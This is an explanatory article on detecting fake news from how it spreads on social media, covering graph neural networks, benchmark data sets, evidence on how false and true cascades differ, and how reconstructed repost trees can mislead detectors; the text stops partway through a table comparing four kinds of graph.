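# Detecting fake news from how it spreads: graph neural networks, social cascades and their weaknesses

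## News cascades and graph neural networks: the basics

Propagation-based fake news detection uses machine learning to judge whether a news story is false based on how it spreads on social media. A detector takes as input the record of who posted the story, who shared or answered it, and whom they were answering, and outputs a label such as "fake" or "real". Since about 2020 the usual tool has been the graph neural network, a kind of model for data whose items have links between them. The two best-known detectors are Bi-GCN and UPFD. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bi-GCN, which works on the tree of reposts and replies under a post. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (Dou, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced UPFD, which represents each person who shared a story using their earlier posts.

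Human fact-checkers do the same job by hand, and *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) gives this as the reason for their poor coverage and low speed. An automatic detector could in principle label every story on a platform while people are still sharing it.

### Fake news, rumours and cascades

There is no agreed definition of fake news. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020) gives a broad definition and a narrow one. The broad definition is false news, where "news" includes claims, speeches and posts about public figures and organisations. The narrow definition covers only intentionally false news published by a news outlet. Intent is hard to establish, and the available data sets mostly record whether a claim is false, with little about why anyone made it. In practice, the term in this field therefore means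 verifiably false news. The label usually comes from fact-checkers.

A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) stress in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* that it may turn out to be true or false, or may never be settled. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) includes two examples from November 2014. In one, Twitter users spread word of a secret Toronto concert by the singer Prince, supposedly planned for the same evening. Fans lined up outside the venue, but no concert took place. In the other, the claim was that a museum in Bern would accept an art collection kept by the son of a Nazi-era dealer, and the museum accepted it.

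Papers use the word "rumour" inconsistently. Ma and colleagues equate rumours with fake information in their abstract, then adopt the wider sense in their introduction. The survey *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019) points out that "rumour detection" means separating rumours from ordinary news in some papers and deciding whether a rumour is true in others. Several of the data sets below combine the two tasks, using the classes "non-rumour", "true", "false" and "unverified".

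A cascade is an original post and all the shares or replies that descend from it. In November 2016 Eric Tucker, a Twitter user with about 40 followers, posted that buses had brought paid protesters to a demonstration in Austin, Texas. He was wrong, but Twitter users shared the post more than 16,000 times within a couple of days, according to Ma and colleagues. His post and its shares and replies on Twitter form one cascade. A news article usually sets off many cascades, because each person who posts the link starts a new one. *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (Han, Karunasekera and Leckie, 2020) connects these cascades by adding a node for the article itself.

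The propagation graph is the cascade drawn as a tree. The story or source post is the root, each sharer or reply is a further node, and an edge (a link between two nodes) records that one person shared from or answered another. In the UPFD graphs, which *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) still used, the root is a news article. An edge from the root to a user represents a direct tweet of the article, and an edge between two users represents a retweet. Some other detectors use a user-news graph, which links every user to every story they shared in one large graph. *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2023) classifies graph-based detectors partly by this difference. Propagation-based methods build a separate graph for each story, while what the paper calls social context methods place many stories in one graph.

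### The task

A training set consists of pairs $(G_1, y_1), (G_2, y_2), \ldots$, where $G_i$ is a propagation graph with numerical features attached to every node and $y_i$ is the label of the whole tree. The aim is to learn a function $f$ that correctly labels trees outside the training set. The label set may be {false, true} or, in the harder version, {non-rumour, false, true, unverified}. Individual posts are not labelled, so a single $y_i$ covers both the replies that dispute the story and those that support it.

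A text-only detector uses a language model to turn a story's words into numbers, then classifies the story from those numbers. It needs no cascade, so it can run as soon as a story appears. But a careful writer can reword a false story to get past it, and it depends on the language of its training data. Han and colleagues cite both weaknesses as reasons to use how a story spreads.

In practice, methods that detect fake news from how it spreads can also use text. Bi-GCN starts from the words of the posts in the propagation tree, and UPFD combines the article's text with evidence from the users who shared it. Han and colleagues come closer to relying on spread alone, since they leave out text.

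### Inside a graph neural network

**Node features.** Every node starts with a list of numbers. Bian and colleagues give each post 5,000 numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a higher value when the word is frequent in that post and rare elsewhere. Han and colleagues use eight facts about the account and the tweet, including the number of followers, the account's age and whether Twitter had verified it. Dou and colleagues encode the sharer's most recent 200 tweets. These lists form a table $H$ with one row for each node and one column for each feature.

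**Message passing.** A layer of the network replaces each node's numbers with a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. The most common recipe is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*; more than half of the methods in the survey by Gong and colleagues use it. The rule is

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

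- $H$ is the table of node values before the layer, and $H'$ is the table after it.
- $\hat{A}$ (read "A-hat") holds the links. It starts as a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling then add a 1 for each node's link to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information, and divide the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$, counting $i$ itself.
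- $W$ is a table of weights that training adjusts. It mixes the features with one another. All nodes share the same $W$, so one trained network can run on a tree of ten posts or of ten thousand.
- $\sigma$ ("sigma") is a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Without it, any stack of layers would amount to a single linear step.

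The division matters because a popular post may have hundreds of direct replies, and a plain sum over them would be far larger than the values of every other node. Kipf and Welling also found that repeated layers without their rescaling can make the values explode or vanish.

Each layer moves information one edge further, and Bi-GCN, by Bian and colleagues, uses two layers. Kipf and Welling's original rule treats links as undirected, but replies have a direction, so Bi-GCN's main change is to average separately down and up the tree.

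**An example.** Take a source post A with two replies, B and C, and a further post D that replies to B. Give each post a single feature: 4 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 6 for D. To keep the arithmetic visible, let $W$ be 1 and replace the GCN weights with a plain average of each node and its neighbours. After one round:

- A has neighbours B and C, so it becomes (4 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 2.
- B has neighbours A and D, so it becomes (0 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 3.33.
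- C has only A, so it becomes (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.
- D has only B, so it becomes (6 + 0) / 2 = 3.

The four new values average 2.83, while the starting values averaged 3, so the links have changed the result. If D had replied to A instead of B, the new values would be 3, 2, 3 and 5, with an average of 3.25. The posts are the same and only the reply links differ, which is how the shape of a cascade affects the verdict. This happens only because the posts start with different features. If all four had started at 5, plain averaging would return 5 for any tree.

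In the original tree, A's value after one round does not depend on D, which is two links away. In the second round, D's influence reaches A through B, and A's value changes from 2 to 2.78.

**Other ways to combine neighbours.** The exact GCN weights would have given 2.15, 3.78, 2.63 and 3 in the first round, with an average of 2.89. The plain average is a variant that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec describe in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) as differing from the GCN rule by a minor normalisation constant. Their main method, GraphSAGE, draws a fixed-size random sample of a node's neighbours, combines them by an average or another function, and places the result beside the node's own values instead of blending the two. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues in *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), computes a separate weight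 for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes, so one reply can count for more than another.

**Readout.** Kipf and Welling predicted a label for each node, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network. A fake news detector needs one label for the whole tree, so it must merge all the rows of $H'$ into a single vector. Bi-GCN and UPFD both average the rows, as the example did to get 2.83. The vector has the same length for every story, which is convenient because cascades can range from 10 to 59,318 posts, as they do in the Weibo data that Bian and colleagues use. But averaging hides size, since a small cascade and a huge one can have the same average.

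**Classifier and loss.** One or more ordinary neural network layers turn the readout vector into a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one tree is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example, with invented weights, the classifier subtracts 2 from the readout and converts the result, 0.83, into a 0.70 probability of "fake". The loss is 0.36 if the story is fake and 1.19 if it is real, because the model then gave the correct label a probability of only 0.30. An optimiser adjusts the classifier's weights and every $W$ together, in small steps that lower the total loss over the training trees.

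### The benchmarks

Six data sets recur in the experiments on these detectors. A "story" in the table is one labelled tree.

| Data set | Platform | Stories | Classes | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Twitter | 1,490 | non-rumour, true, false, unverified (370 to 374 each) | rumour-debunking sites such as Snopes and Emergent |
| Twitter16 | Twitter | 818 | the same four (203 to 205 each) | the same |
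| Weibo | Weibo (China) | 4,664 | true (2,351), false (2,313) | community management centre of Sina, Weibo's owner |
| PHEME | Twitter | 2,402 | true (1,067), false (638), unverified (697) | journalists |
| Politifact | Twitter | 314 | fake, real (157 each) | journalists and experts at PolitiFact |
| Gossipcop | Twitter | 5,464 | fake, real (2,732 each) | GossipCop ratings for fake, the outlet E! Online for real |

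Ma and colleagues built Twitter15 and Twitter16 from collections of news events, keeping only posts that many people had retweeted or answered. Each label applies to the source post, so a post that denies a false rumour is labelled true. The Weibo data come from *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues.

PHEME covers nine news events, among them the 2014 Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. According to *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018), the full collection has 6,425 conversation threads, of which 4,023 are non-rumours. Graph-based work such as *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (2021) uses the other 2,402, which are rumours. Labelling the rumours took professional judgement. When a member of Kochkina's team who was not a journalist labelled them independently, the new labels matched the originals on only 60 to 65% of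 the rumour stories from the five largest events.

Politifact and Gossipcop are the two parts of *FakeNewsNet*, a collection by Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018). GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news, scored stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues labeled those below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, so Shu and colleagues took real stories from E! Online and counted all its articles as true. The label in Gossipcop therefore also tracks the publisher. The table gives the graph versions that Dou and colleagues released, which were built to be half fake. The original Gossipcop collection has about three real articles for each fake one.

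The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on how many classes a dataset has and how balanced they are. Random guessing is right 25% of the time on Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have four balanced classes, and 50% of the time on Weibo, Politifact and Gossipcop, which have two. PHEME's classes are uneven, and a detector that answered "true" to every rumour would score 44%. An accuracy of 60% would be well above chance on Twitter15 but close to useless on Politifact.

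## Why the spread of a story might show whether it is false

Rewording can get a false story past a text-only detector. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (Chuai and Zhao, 2020) describes a continuing contest in which fabricators can learn what to change from the same features that help a detector. The way a story spreads looked harder to manipulate, because other people decide whether to share it, so a publisher would have to control many accounts to fake a cascade.

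Reposts also take the same form in every language. *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found similar differences in how fake and real news spread on Weibo and on Japanese Twitter, without using the text or the users' profiles.

The people who share a story may also help show whether it is false. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that confirm one's existing beliefs. If people share what fits their views, a false story will attract those who already hold the views it supports, and a detector trained to recognise this audience could spot it when it shares another story. UPFD relies on this idea when it describes sharers by their past posts.

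*A Study on Information Disorders on Social Networks* (Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023) reports an objection from the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his co-authors, who found a large gap between what people believe and what they share. They attribute it mainly to inattention, with many users passing on a false story without considering whether it is true. A detector can work without identifying anyone's motive, but motives would affect who shares a story. People who share out of conviction should have recognisable histories, while inattentive sharers may look much like everyone else who saw the post.

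### Features chosen by hand

Before graph neural networks, researchers chose measurements of a cascade themselves and gave them to an ordinary classifier. Zhou and Zafarani list several of these measurements, including size, depth, breadth and similarity to other cascades in the collection. They credit the use of size and depth to Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, who studied the credibility of tweets in 2011.

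*Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (Sharma, He and colleagues, 2020) summarises the most predictive features from that 2011 work, a 2013 study by Kwon and colleagues and a later study by Liu and colleagues. Compared with true stories, fake ones spread more from accounts with few connections to accounts with many, drew repeated spikes of attention and had cascade trees that were deeper relative to their breadth.

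The direction of flow makes intuitive sense because a government agency or newspaper starts with a large following, so its news mostly spreads outwards from its own account. An invented story often starts with an ordinary user and has to reach larger accounts to spread widely.

### The Twitter evidence

The best-known evidence for a difference in spread comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. The verdicts came from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. To find the cascades, the team searched for replies that linked to one of the fact-checkers' sites, went back to the tweet that each reply answered, and gathered all its retweets. They then measured four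 properties of each tree:

- **Size** is the number of users in the cascade.
- **Depth** is the number of retweet steps from the original tweet to the furthest user.
- **Maximum breadth** is the largest number of users at any one depth.
- **Structural virality** is the average distance, counted in links, between all pairs of users in the tree.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed the last measure to separate two ways of becoming popular. In a broadcast, one account reaches almost everyone directly. In viral spread, many people each pass the item to a few others. Depth is a poor guide, because a large broadcast with one long side branch is deep. Average distance from the source fails too, since a post may travel down a long chain and then reach thousands of people through one popular account. For a tree $T$ with $n$ nodes, structural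 virality is

$$\nu(T) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between nodes $i$ and $j$. For a pure broadcast it equals $2(n-1)/n$, which is close to 2 at any large size. For a single chain it equals $(n+1)/3$. A cascade of 100 users can therefore score anywhere from 1.98 to 33.7.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category of news, and most of all in politics. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The deepest false cascades went more than 19 steps, while no true cascade went deeper than 10. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False cascades also had higher structural virality, meaning that more of their growth came from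 person-to-person sharing.

The people who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, tweeted less and had newer accounts, which should have slowed the false stories down. But after controlling for the original tweeter's account, the team estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. They suspected that novelty explained the difference, so they compared the topics of rumour tweets with a sample of the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours were more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

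Bots did not explain the gap. The main conclusions held whether the team removed the accounts that a detection algorithm identified as automated or kept them in. Bots sped up true and false news about equally. These results support the idea that cascades reflect human choices, at least for the ordinary bot traffic of those years. The study did not examine accounts run to mislead a fake news detector.

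Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random, so Vosoughi and colleagues built a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. Three students judged these independently and agreed on 90% of them. The differences reappeared, but they were small. The team reports them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single cut-off separates them completely.

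On a set with equal numbers of true and false stories, the best single cut-off has an accuracy of $(1 + D)/2$, where $D$ is the K-S statistic. This is because a cut-off that catches a share $p$ of the false stories and wrongly flags a share $q$ of the true ones is right on $(1 + p - q)/2$ of the set, and $D$ is the largest possible $p - q$, whether the cut-off flags the stories above it or below it. In the table, the first four rows use the second sample. The remaining rows use the main data, and their accuracy figures are for judging one sharer, reply or tweet at a time.

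| Measure | False compared with true | K-S statistic | Best accuracy from one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade size | larger | 0.131 | 57% |
| Cascade depth | deeper | 0.139 | 57% |
| Maximum breadth | broader | 0.139 | 57% |
| Structural virality | higher | 0.066 | 53% |
| Sharers' followers | fewer | 0.104 | 55% |
| Accounts sharers follow | fewer | 0.136 | 57% |
| Age of sharers' accounts | newer | 0.125 | 56% |
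| Surprise in replies | more | 0.205 | 60% |
| Novelty of the tweet | more novel | 0.457 | 73% |

With 126,000 cascades, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so the main finding could hold even if any one property of a cascade's shape were very poor at detecting false stories. The widest gap in the table is in novelty, which describes the content of the tweet rather than how it spread.

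Other studies mostly agree that false stories spread more than true ones. Mendoza and colleagues, working with Chilean fact-checkers, found that false content spread faster and reached more users than true content on Twitter and Facebook, though much less clearly on Instagram. An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours by Friggeri and colleagues found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and the true ones were shared more on average. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it inconclusive because the sample was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013.

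### Weibo

Chuai and Zhao compared 22,479 fake and 10,000 true items posted on Weibo from 2011 to 2016. Fake news again had higher structural virality, with a K-S statistic of about 0.159. By the same arithmetic, a single cut-off on structural virality would correctly classify about 58% of a balanced set.

Zhao and colleagues found a much sharper separation among 1,701 fake and 492 real stories on Weibo, all with more than 200 reposts. In one typical real cascade, about 78% of users reposted directly from the creator, against about 45% in a typical fake one. Their "characteristic distance", which describes how slowly the number of user pairs falls as the distance between the two users grows, was 4.26 for fake news and 2.59 for real news. They also scored how strongly each measure's value indicated that a story was fake or real, on a scale where 50% means no information. Their three measures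 scored between 74.6% and 78.2% over a cascade's whole life, and nearly as high after five hours.

Part of the difference may come from how each study defined real news. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false claims with true claims that people had also doubted enough to check. Zhao and colleagues compared fabricated stories with posts from accounts that Weibo had verified, mostly government bodies and newspapers. Official accounts have large audiences, which should produce broad, shallow cascades whether or not the post is true.

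They tried to rule this out with real stories from unofficial accounts, 51 in the main data and 2,000 in an additional set, and the separation remained. But the comparison is still between ordinary news and fabricated news, so it can't show that the same measures would separate a true rumour from a false one, which is the harder task in four-class data such as Twitter15.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

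A cascade's size, depth, breadth and structural virality are related. A story that reaches 50,000 people must spread broadly, deeply or both. If false stories reach more people than true ones, their cascades will tend to be deeper and broader even if people share both kinds in the same way.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested whether size accounts for the differences between true and false cascades in the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues. According to Orozco Camacho's reading-group slides on the paper, Juul and Ugander matched each true cascade with a random false cascade of the same size and left out any cascade without a match. They then compared the matched groups on the original measures, including the time taken to reach a given number of users.

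Juul writes in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that false news spreads in bigger cascades than true news, but that true and false cascades of the same size do not differ significantly.

The method can detect differences where they exist. When Juul and Ugander applied it to the videos, images, news stories and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected, the structural differences persisted. Petitions are the clearest case. In Goel and colleagues' data on cascades of at least 100 users, petitions had a median structural virality between 7 and 8 at every size, while images and videos stayed below 3 even above 10,000 reposts. Goel and colleagues suspect that celebrities spread images and videos in large broadcasts, and that petitions have few such channels.

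#### Why size can absorb shape

Juul and Ugander also asked when this should happen in theory. One of their models was SIR, a standard epidemic model, applied to an unlimited population where anyone can reach anyone. Each active spreader passes the story on at one rate and loses interest at another, and $R_0$ is the first rate divided by the second. The next event is a new share with probability $R_0/(1+R_0)$ and a spreader losing interest with probability $1/(1+R_0)$, regardless of how many people are active.

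A finished cascade of $s$ people always contains $s-1$ shares and $s$ drop-outs. The probability of a particular tree $T$ of that size is therefore

$$P(T) = c(T)\,\frac{R_0^{\,s-1}}{(1+R_0)^{2s-1}}$$

Here $c(T)$ depends on the order of events and on which spreader acts each time, but not on $R_0$. The fraction is the same for every tree of size $s$, so raising $R_0$ makes large cascades more common but leaves the mix of shapes at each size unchanged.

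Simulations of 30,000 cascades per setting confirmed this for SIR and for the independent cascade model, in which each sharer gets one chance to pass the story to each contact. Cascades of equal size from different models had different shapes. The match between true and false news is therefore evidence that both spread by similar rules and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

Twitter is not an unlimited population of equals, since a few accounts have millions of followers. Goel and colleagues ran simple contagion models on simulated networks of 25 million people, and even the version that included such accounts failed to reproduce the variety of shapes in their data. So the formula shows how size could account for the differences in shape, but the evidence that it largely does on Twitter comes from the matched comparison.

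#### What this means for a classifier

The odds that a story with tree $T$ of size $s$ is false, compared with true, are

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid T)}{P(\text{true}\mid T)} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(s\mid \text{false})}{P(s\mid \text{true})} \times \frac{P(T\mid s,\text{false})}{P(T\mid s,\text{true})}$$

If true and false cascades of equal size have the same distribution of shapes, the last fraction is 1 for every tree. In that case, a classifier given only the tree, with no text, times or user details, cannot beat one that counts the users. The count is a weak signal, since a single cut-off gives 57% in the table above. In a benchmark, cascade size can also reflect how the compilers collected the stories.

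Shape still varies a great deal. In Goel and colleagues' sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 users, structural virality ranged from about 2 to 34. But in the matched Twitter data, these differences had little to do with whether a story was true. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives Ugander's example of a platform that could warn users about stories that have come through a long chain of sharers, which would slow true and false stories equally. A detector that treats long chains as suspicious would likewise flag true stories along with false ones.

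Most posts spread too little to form much of a pattern. Goel and colleagues followed about a billion cascades and found an average size of 1.3. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 users.

The result is limited because five summary measures can agree while finer patterns differ, and a neural network might detect those patterns. The matching also drops the false cascades that are larger than any true one, although size alone already identifies those. On Weibo, however, Zhao and colleagues found that fake and real stories had similar size distributions and that characteristic distance had little correlation with size, so size is unlikely to explain the gap in characteristic distance. Shape may still help a detector separate fabrications from ordinary news.

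### Timing, people and replies

A propagation graph usually contains more than links. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) studied how many further shares each of 3.7 million retweets attracted, and how quickly, in 126,301 Twitter cascades. Sharing declined as a rumour aged, and declined more for false rumours. It also declined with depth in the cascade, but more for true ones.

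Pröllochs and Feuerriegel had considered that a crowd might filter out a false story once enough people have looked at it. The depth result instead suggests herding, in which users follow those who shared before them. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for variation between cascades and between users. But their estimates are averages over millions of retweets and do not show how well timing would classify a single story.

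Whether false stories appear to spread faster or slower than true ones also depends on what one measures. Sharma and colleagues found longer average gaps between posts in fake stories than in true ones, in two Twitter collections of 111 and 992 stories. This could still be consistent with the finding that falsehood travels faster, because they treated all posts about a story as one cascade, including separate posts over many months. A false story that keeps coming back would then have long gaps. A timing rule that works on single retweet trees could therefore fail on whole stories.

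The people who share a story also provide evidence about whether it is false. A cascade has one shape but may have thousands of sharers, so small differences between individuals can add up. Suppose a cut-off on one trait classifies a single sharer correctly 57% of the time. If 100 sharers were independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 90% of the time. Real sharers follow one another and have similar interests, so the gain is smaller, but it is still a reason to expect users' traits to be more useful than the links between them.

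Who shares a story can also be a misleading sign of whether it is false. In a 2025 paper, Resnik and co-authors used Twitter data from 2018 to 2021, matched to US voter records, to find articles from reliable outlets that people who shared fake news also shared often. They argue that users repurpose accurate reporting to support misleading narratives. Knowing who shared the articles helped them find this practice, but a detector that judged a story by its sharers could label an accurate article false.

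Replies have the widest gap among the human responses in the table. Some of that gap may come from people who already know the verdict, since Vosoughi and colleagues found every cascade in the main Twitter sample through a reply that linked to a fact-checking site.

Corrections can change the cascade too. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares posts that received a corrective note from other users with estimates of how the same posts would have fared without one, and finds sizable reductions in engagement. A detector trained on complete cascades may therefore learn partly from the reaction to a fact-check, and that reaction does not exist yet when a story starts to spread.

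## Turning platform records into a propagation graph

Depth, breadth and structural virality all depend on knowing who shared a story from whom, which platforms usually don't provide. When someone reshares a post, the record credits the original poster, even if the person saw it through a friend's reshare. On X, formerly Twitter, the API (the service through which programs request data) returns a list of the accounts that reposted a post. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) reconstructs nearly 4.9 million repost cascades from such data by linking each sharer to the most recent earlier candidate, but acknowledges that precise reconstruction is impossible.

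If a researcher takes the platform's record literally, every repost cascade is a star, with the source in the middle and each sharer one link away. The shape of a star depends only on the number of sharers, so the links give a detector no information beyond that number. To get a more informative tree, the researcher has to guess each sharer's parent, meaning the account they shared from. The first sharer can only have shared from the source, the second has two possible parents, the third has three, and so on. A cascade with $k$ sharers therefore has $k!$ possible trees, which is 6 for three sharers and more than 3.6 million for ten.

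Replies are easier, because a reply records which post it answers.

### UPFD's two rules

Dou and colleagues put the sharers of a story in order of time and choose a parent for each with two rules:

1. If the sharer follows at least one account that had already shared the story, the parent is the most recent of those accounts. The reasoning is that Twitter's app showed the latest tweets first.
2. If the sharer follows none of them, including the source, the parent is the account with the most followers, since more people see its posts.

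Both rules are reasonable guesses about what a user saw on screen, but they can be wrong even in a tiny cascade. If account S posts a story and A, B and C all reshare it directly from S, the true tree is a star of depth 1.

| Account | Minutes after the first post | Followers | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 2,000 | – |
| A | 10 | 1,000 | S |
| B | 30 | 7,000 | S and A |
| C | 40 | 300 | none of the others |

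A follows only S, so the first rule correctly attaches A to S. B follows both S and A, and A shared more recently, so the same rule wrongly attaches B to A. C found S's post through a search and follows nobody in the cascade, so the second rule wrongly attaches C to B, which has the most followers. The result is the chain S–A–B–C, with a depth of 3 instead of 1 and a maximum breadth of 1 instead of 3.

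The mistake also changes the probability that a classifier gives. If S, A, B and C have the feature values 4, 0, 2 and 6 in both graphs, one round of the plain averaging from the first section gives a readout of 3.25 for the star and 2.67 for the chain. The toy classifier from that section would then give the story a 0.78 probability of being fake from the star and 0.66 from the chain.

The published data does not mark these links as guesses. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for building graph neural networks, distributes the UPFD graphs. According to its *torch_geometric.datasets.UPFD* page, two users have a link "if and only if" one retweeted the story from the other. A researcher relying on that page would have no reason to suspect that some links were based on follower counts.

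Some methods consider many possible trees instead of choosing one. On WhatsApp, researchers can see when a message first appears in each group but not how it travelled between groups. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) uses a method by Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, which assumes a hidden network of groups that influence one another. It computes the probability of the observed times by summing over every tree that fits them, then looks for the network that makes those times most likely. The method needs many cascades through the same groups, and messages that appear in only one group contribute nothing.

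### How much the guess matters

One group of researchers measured how much the choice of method changes the tree, using the Twitter cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues. The original trees for those cascades also depend on a guess, that people reshare only from accounts they follow. This has become a weaker assumption as platforms fill feeds with posts from accounts that users don't follow.

The researchers instead chose each parent at random, with probabilities that favour popular accounts and recent posts. The probability that sharer $i$ got the story from an earlier account $j$ is

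$$p_{ij} = \gamma\,\frac{F_j}{\sum_k F_k} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\Delta_{ij}^{-\alpha}}{\sum_k \Delta_{ik}^{-\alpha}}$$

where $F_j$ is the number of followers of $j$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the time between the two posts, and $k$ runs over everyone who posted before $i$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much popularity counts against recency, and a higher $\alpha$ favours very recent posts more strongly.

In the example above, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, the method picks B as C's parent with probability 0.78, A with 0.10 and S, the true parent, with 0.13. It picks S as B's parent with probability 0.49. It would therefore draw the true star about 6% of the time and the false chain about 40% of the time.

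They tried nine combinations of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ and drew 100 versions of each cascade for each combination. Of the roughly 126,000 original cascades, 84,221 had no retweets and 1,242 lacked a follower count, leaving 40,839 to analyze. They compared individual trees only on the 28,062 cascades with at least three users, because a cascade of two users has only one possible tree.

They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of links two trees share divided by the number of links that appear in either. The original and new trees differed more for larger cascades. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the average similarity between the two stayed below 0.2, and it fell below 0.1 when recency had the most weight. Different random versions of the same cascade showed a similar pattern when compared with one another.

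Two trees on the same users have the same number of links, so if their Jaccard index is $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their links. At $J = 0.2$, they share one third and differ on the other two thirds. Where they give a sharer different parents, at most one can be right, so at least one tree must have a third or more of its links wrong. At $J = 0.1$, that minimum rises to about 41%. Nobody can tell which tree is worse, because no platform has published the true paths. Even a platform would have to guess in some cases, since a user may have seen the same post several times before sharing it.

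The summary measures also changed. The table gives the K-S statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions. The first column repeats the gap between false and true stories from the previous section. The other two columns come from the reanalysis. The second gives the gaps between the original trees and the new ones, and the third gives the largest gap among the nine new settings.

| Measure | False and true stories | Original and new trees | Largest gap among new settings |
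|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.139 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Maximum breadth | 0.139 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Structural virality | 0.066 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.10 |

For all three measures, the distribution differs more between the original and new methods than between true and false stories. The comparison is rough because the first column comes from a separate sample of 13,240 cascades. The reanalysis also pools true and false stories, so it doesn't show that the gap between them disappears. If a method makes every cascade deeper, false stories could still have deeper cascades than true ones. But a reported difference in shape of this size could easily depend on the method, so I would want to see it under several methods before relying on it.

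Cascade size doesn't have this problem, because the platform does record how many people shared.

### What reaches the model

The guessed parents enter the GCN rule through $\hat{A}$, the table of links. A wrong parent puts a 1 in the wrong place and changes the neighbour counts $d_i$ by which the rule divides. Counting itself, S has four neighbours in the example's star but only two in the chain. A two-layer network would pass C's features to S in the star, where they are one link apart, but not in the chain, where they are three links apart.

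Assigning a repost to the wrong parent also affects models such as Bi-GCN, which process the two directions of the tree separately. Information from the wrong account then flows down to the sharer, and the sharer's own information flows up to the wrong account. The same error can distort hand-chosen measurements such as depth or the delay between a sharer and its parent.

Measures of an account's influence also depend on how cascades are reconstructed. The same researchers rebuilt 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and ranked accounts by how many reshares each had caused. The rank correlation between this list and one based on the platform's own record was only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. On 4,710 cascades from Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, it was 0.45 to 0.61. The platform's record overstates the influence of original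 posters and understates that of the people who passed their posts on.

The story's words, the sharers' identities and past posts, and the times of their shares do not depend on the guess.

A propagation tree with wrong links can still help a classifier. UPFD's links depend on who follows whom, who has many followers and who shared just before, and all of these may differ between fake and real stories. If researchers build the training and test trees by the same rules, the network can learn from those differences. A gain in accuracy from adding links would then not show that the story's actual path carries the signal. Training a detector on trees from one method and running it on trees from another would also be risky.

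### Four graphs from the same records

A tree of sharers is only one way to arrange the data. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe the raw data as sets of users, news stories and posts, together with the relations between them: who wrote which post, and which post shared which story or other post. Each detector applies its own function to turn this data into a graph, and the paper distinguishes four common kinds of graph that result.

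| Graph | Nodes | What a link means | Depends on guessed parents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer tree, as in UPFD | one story and its sharers | one account shared from the other | yes |
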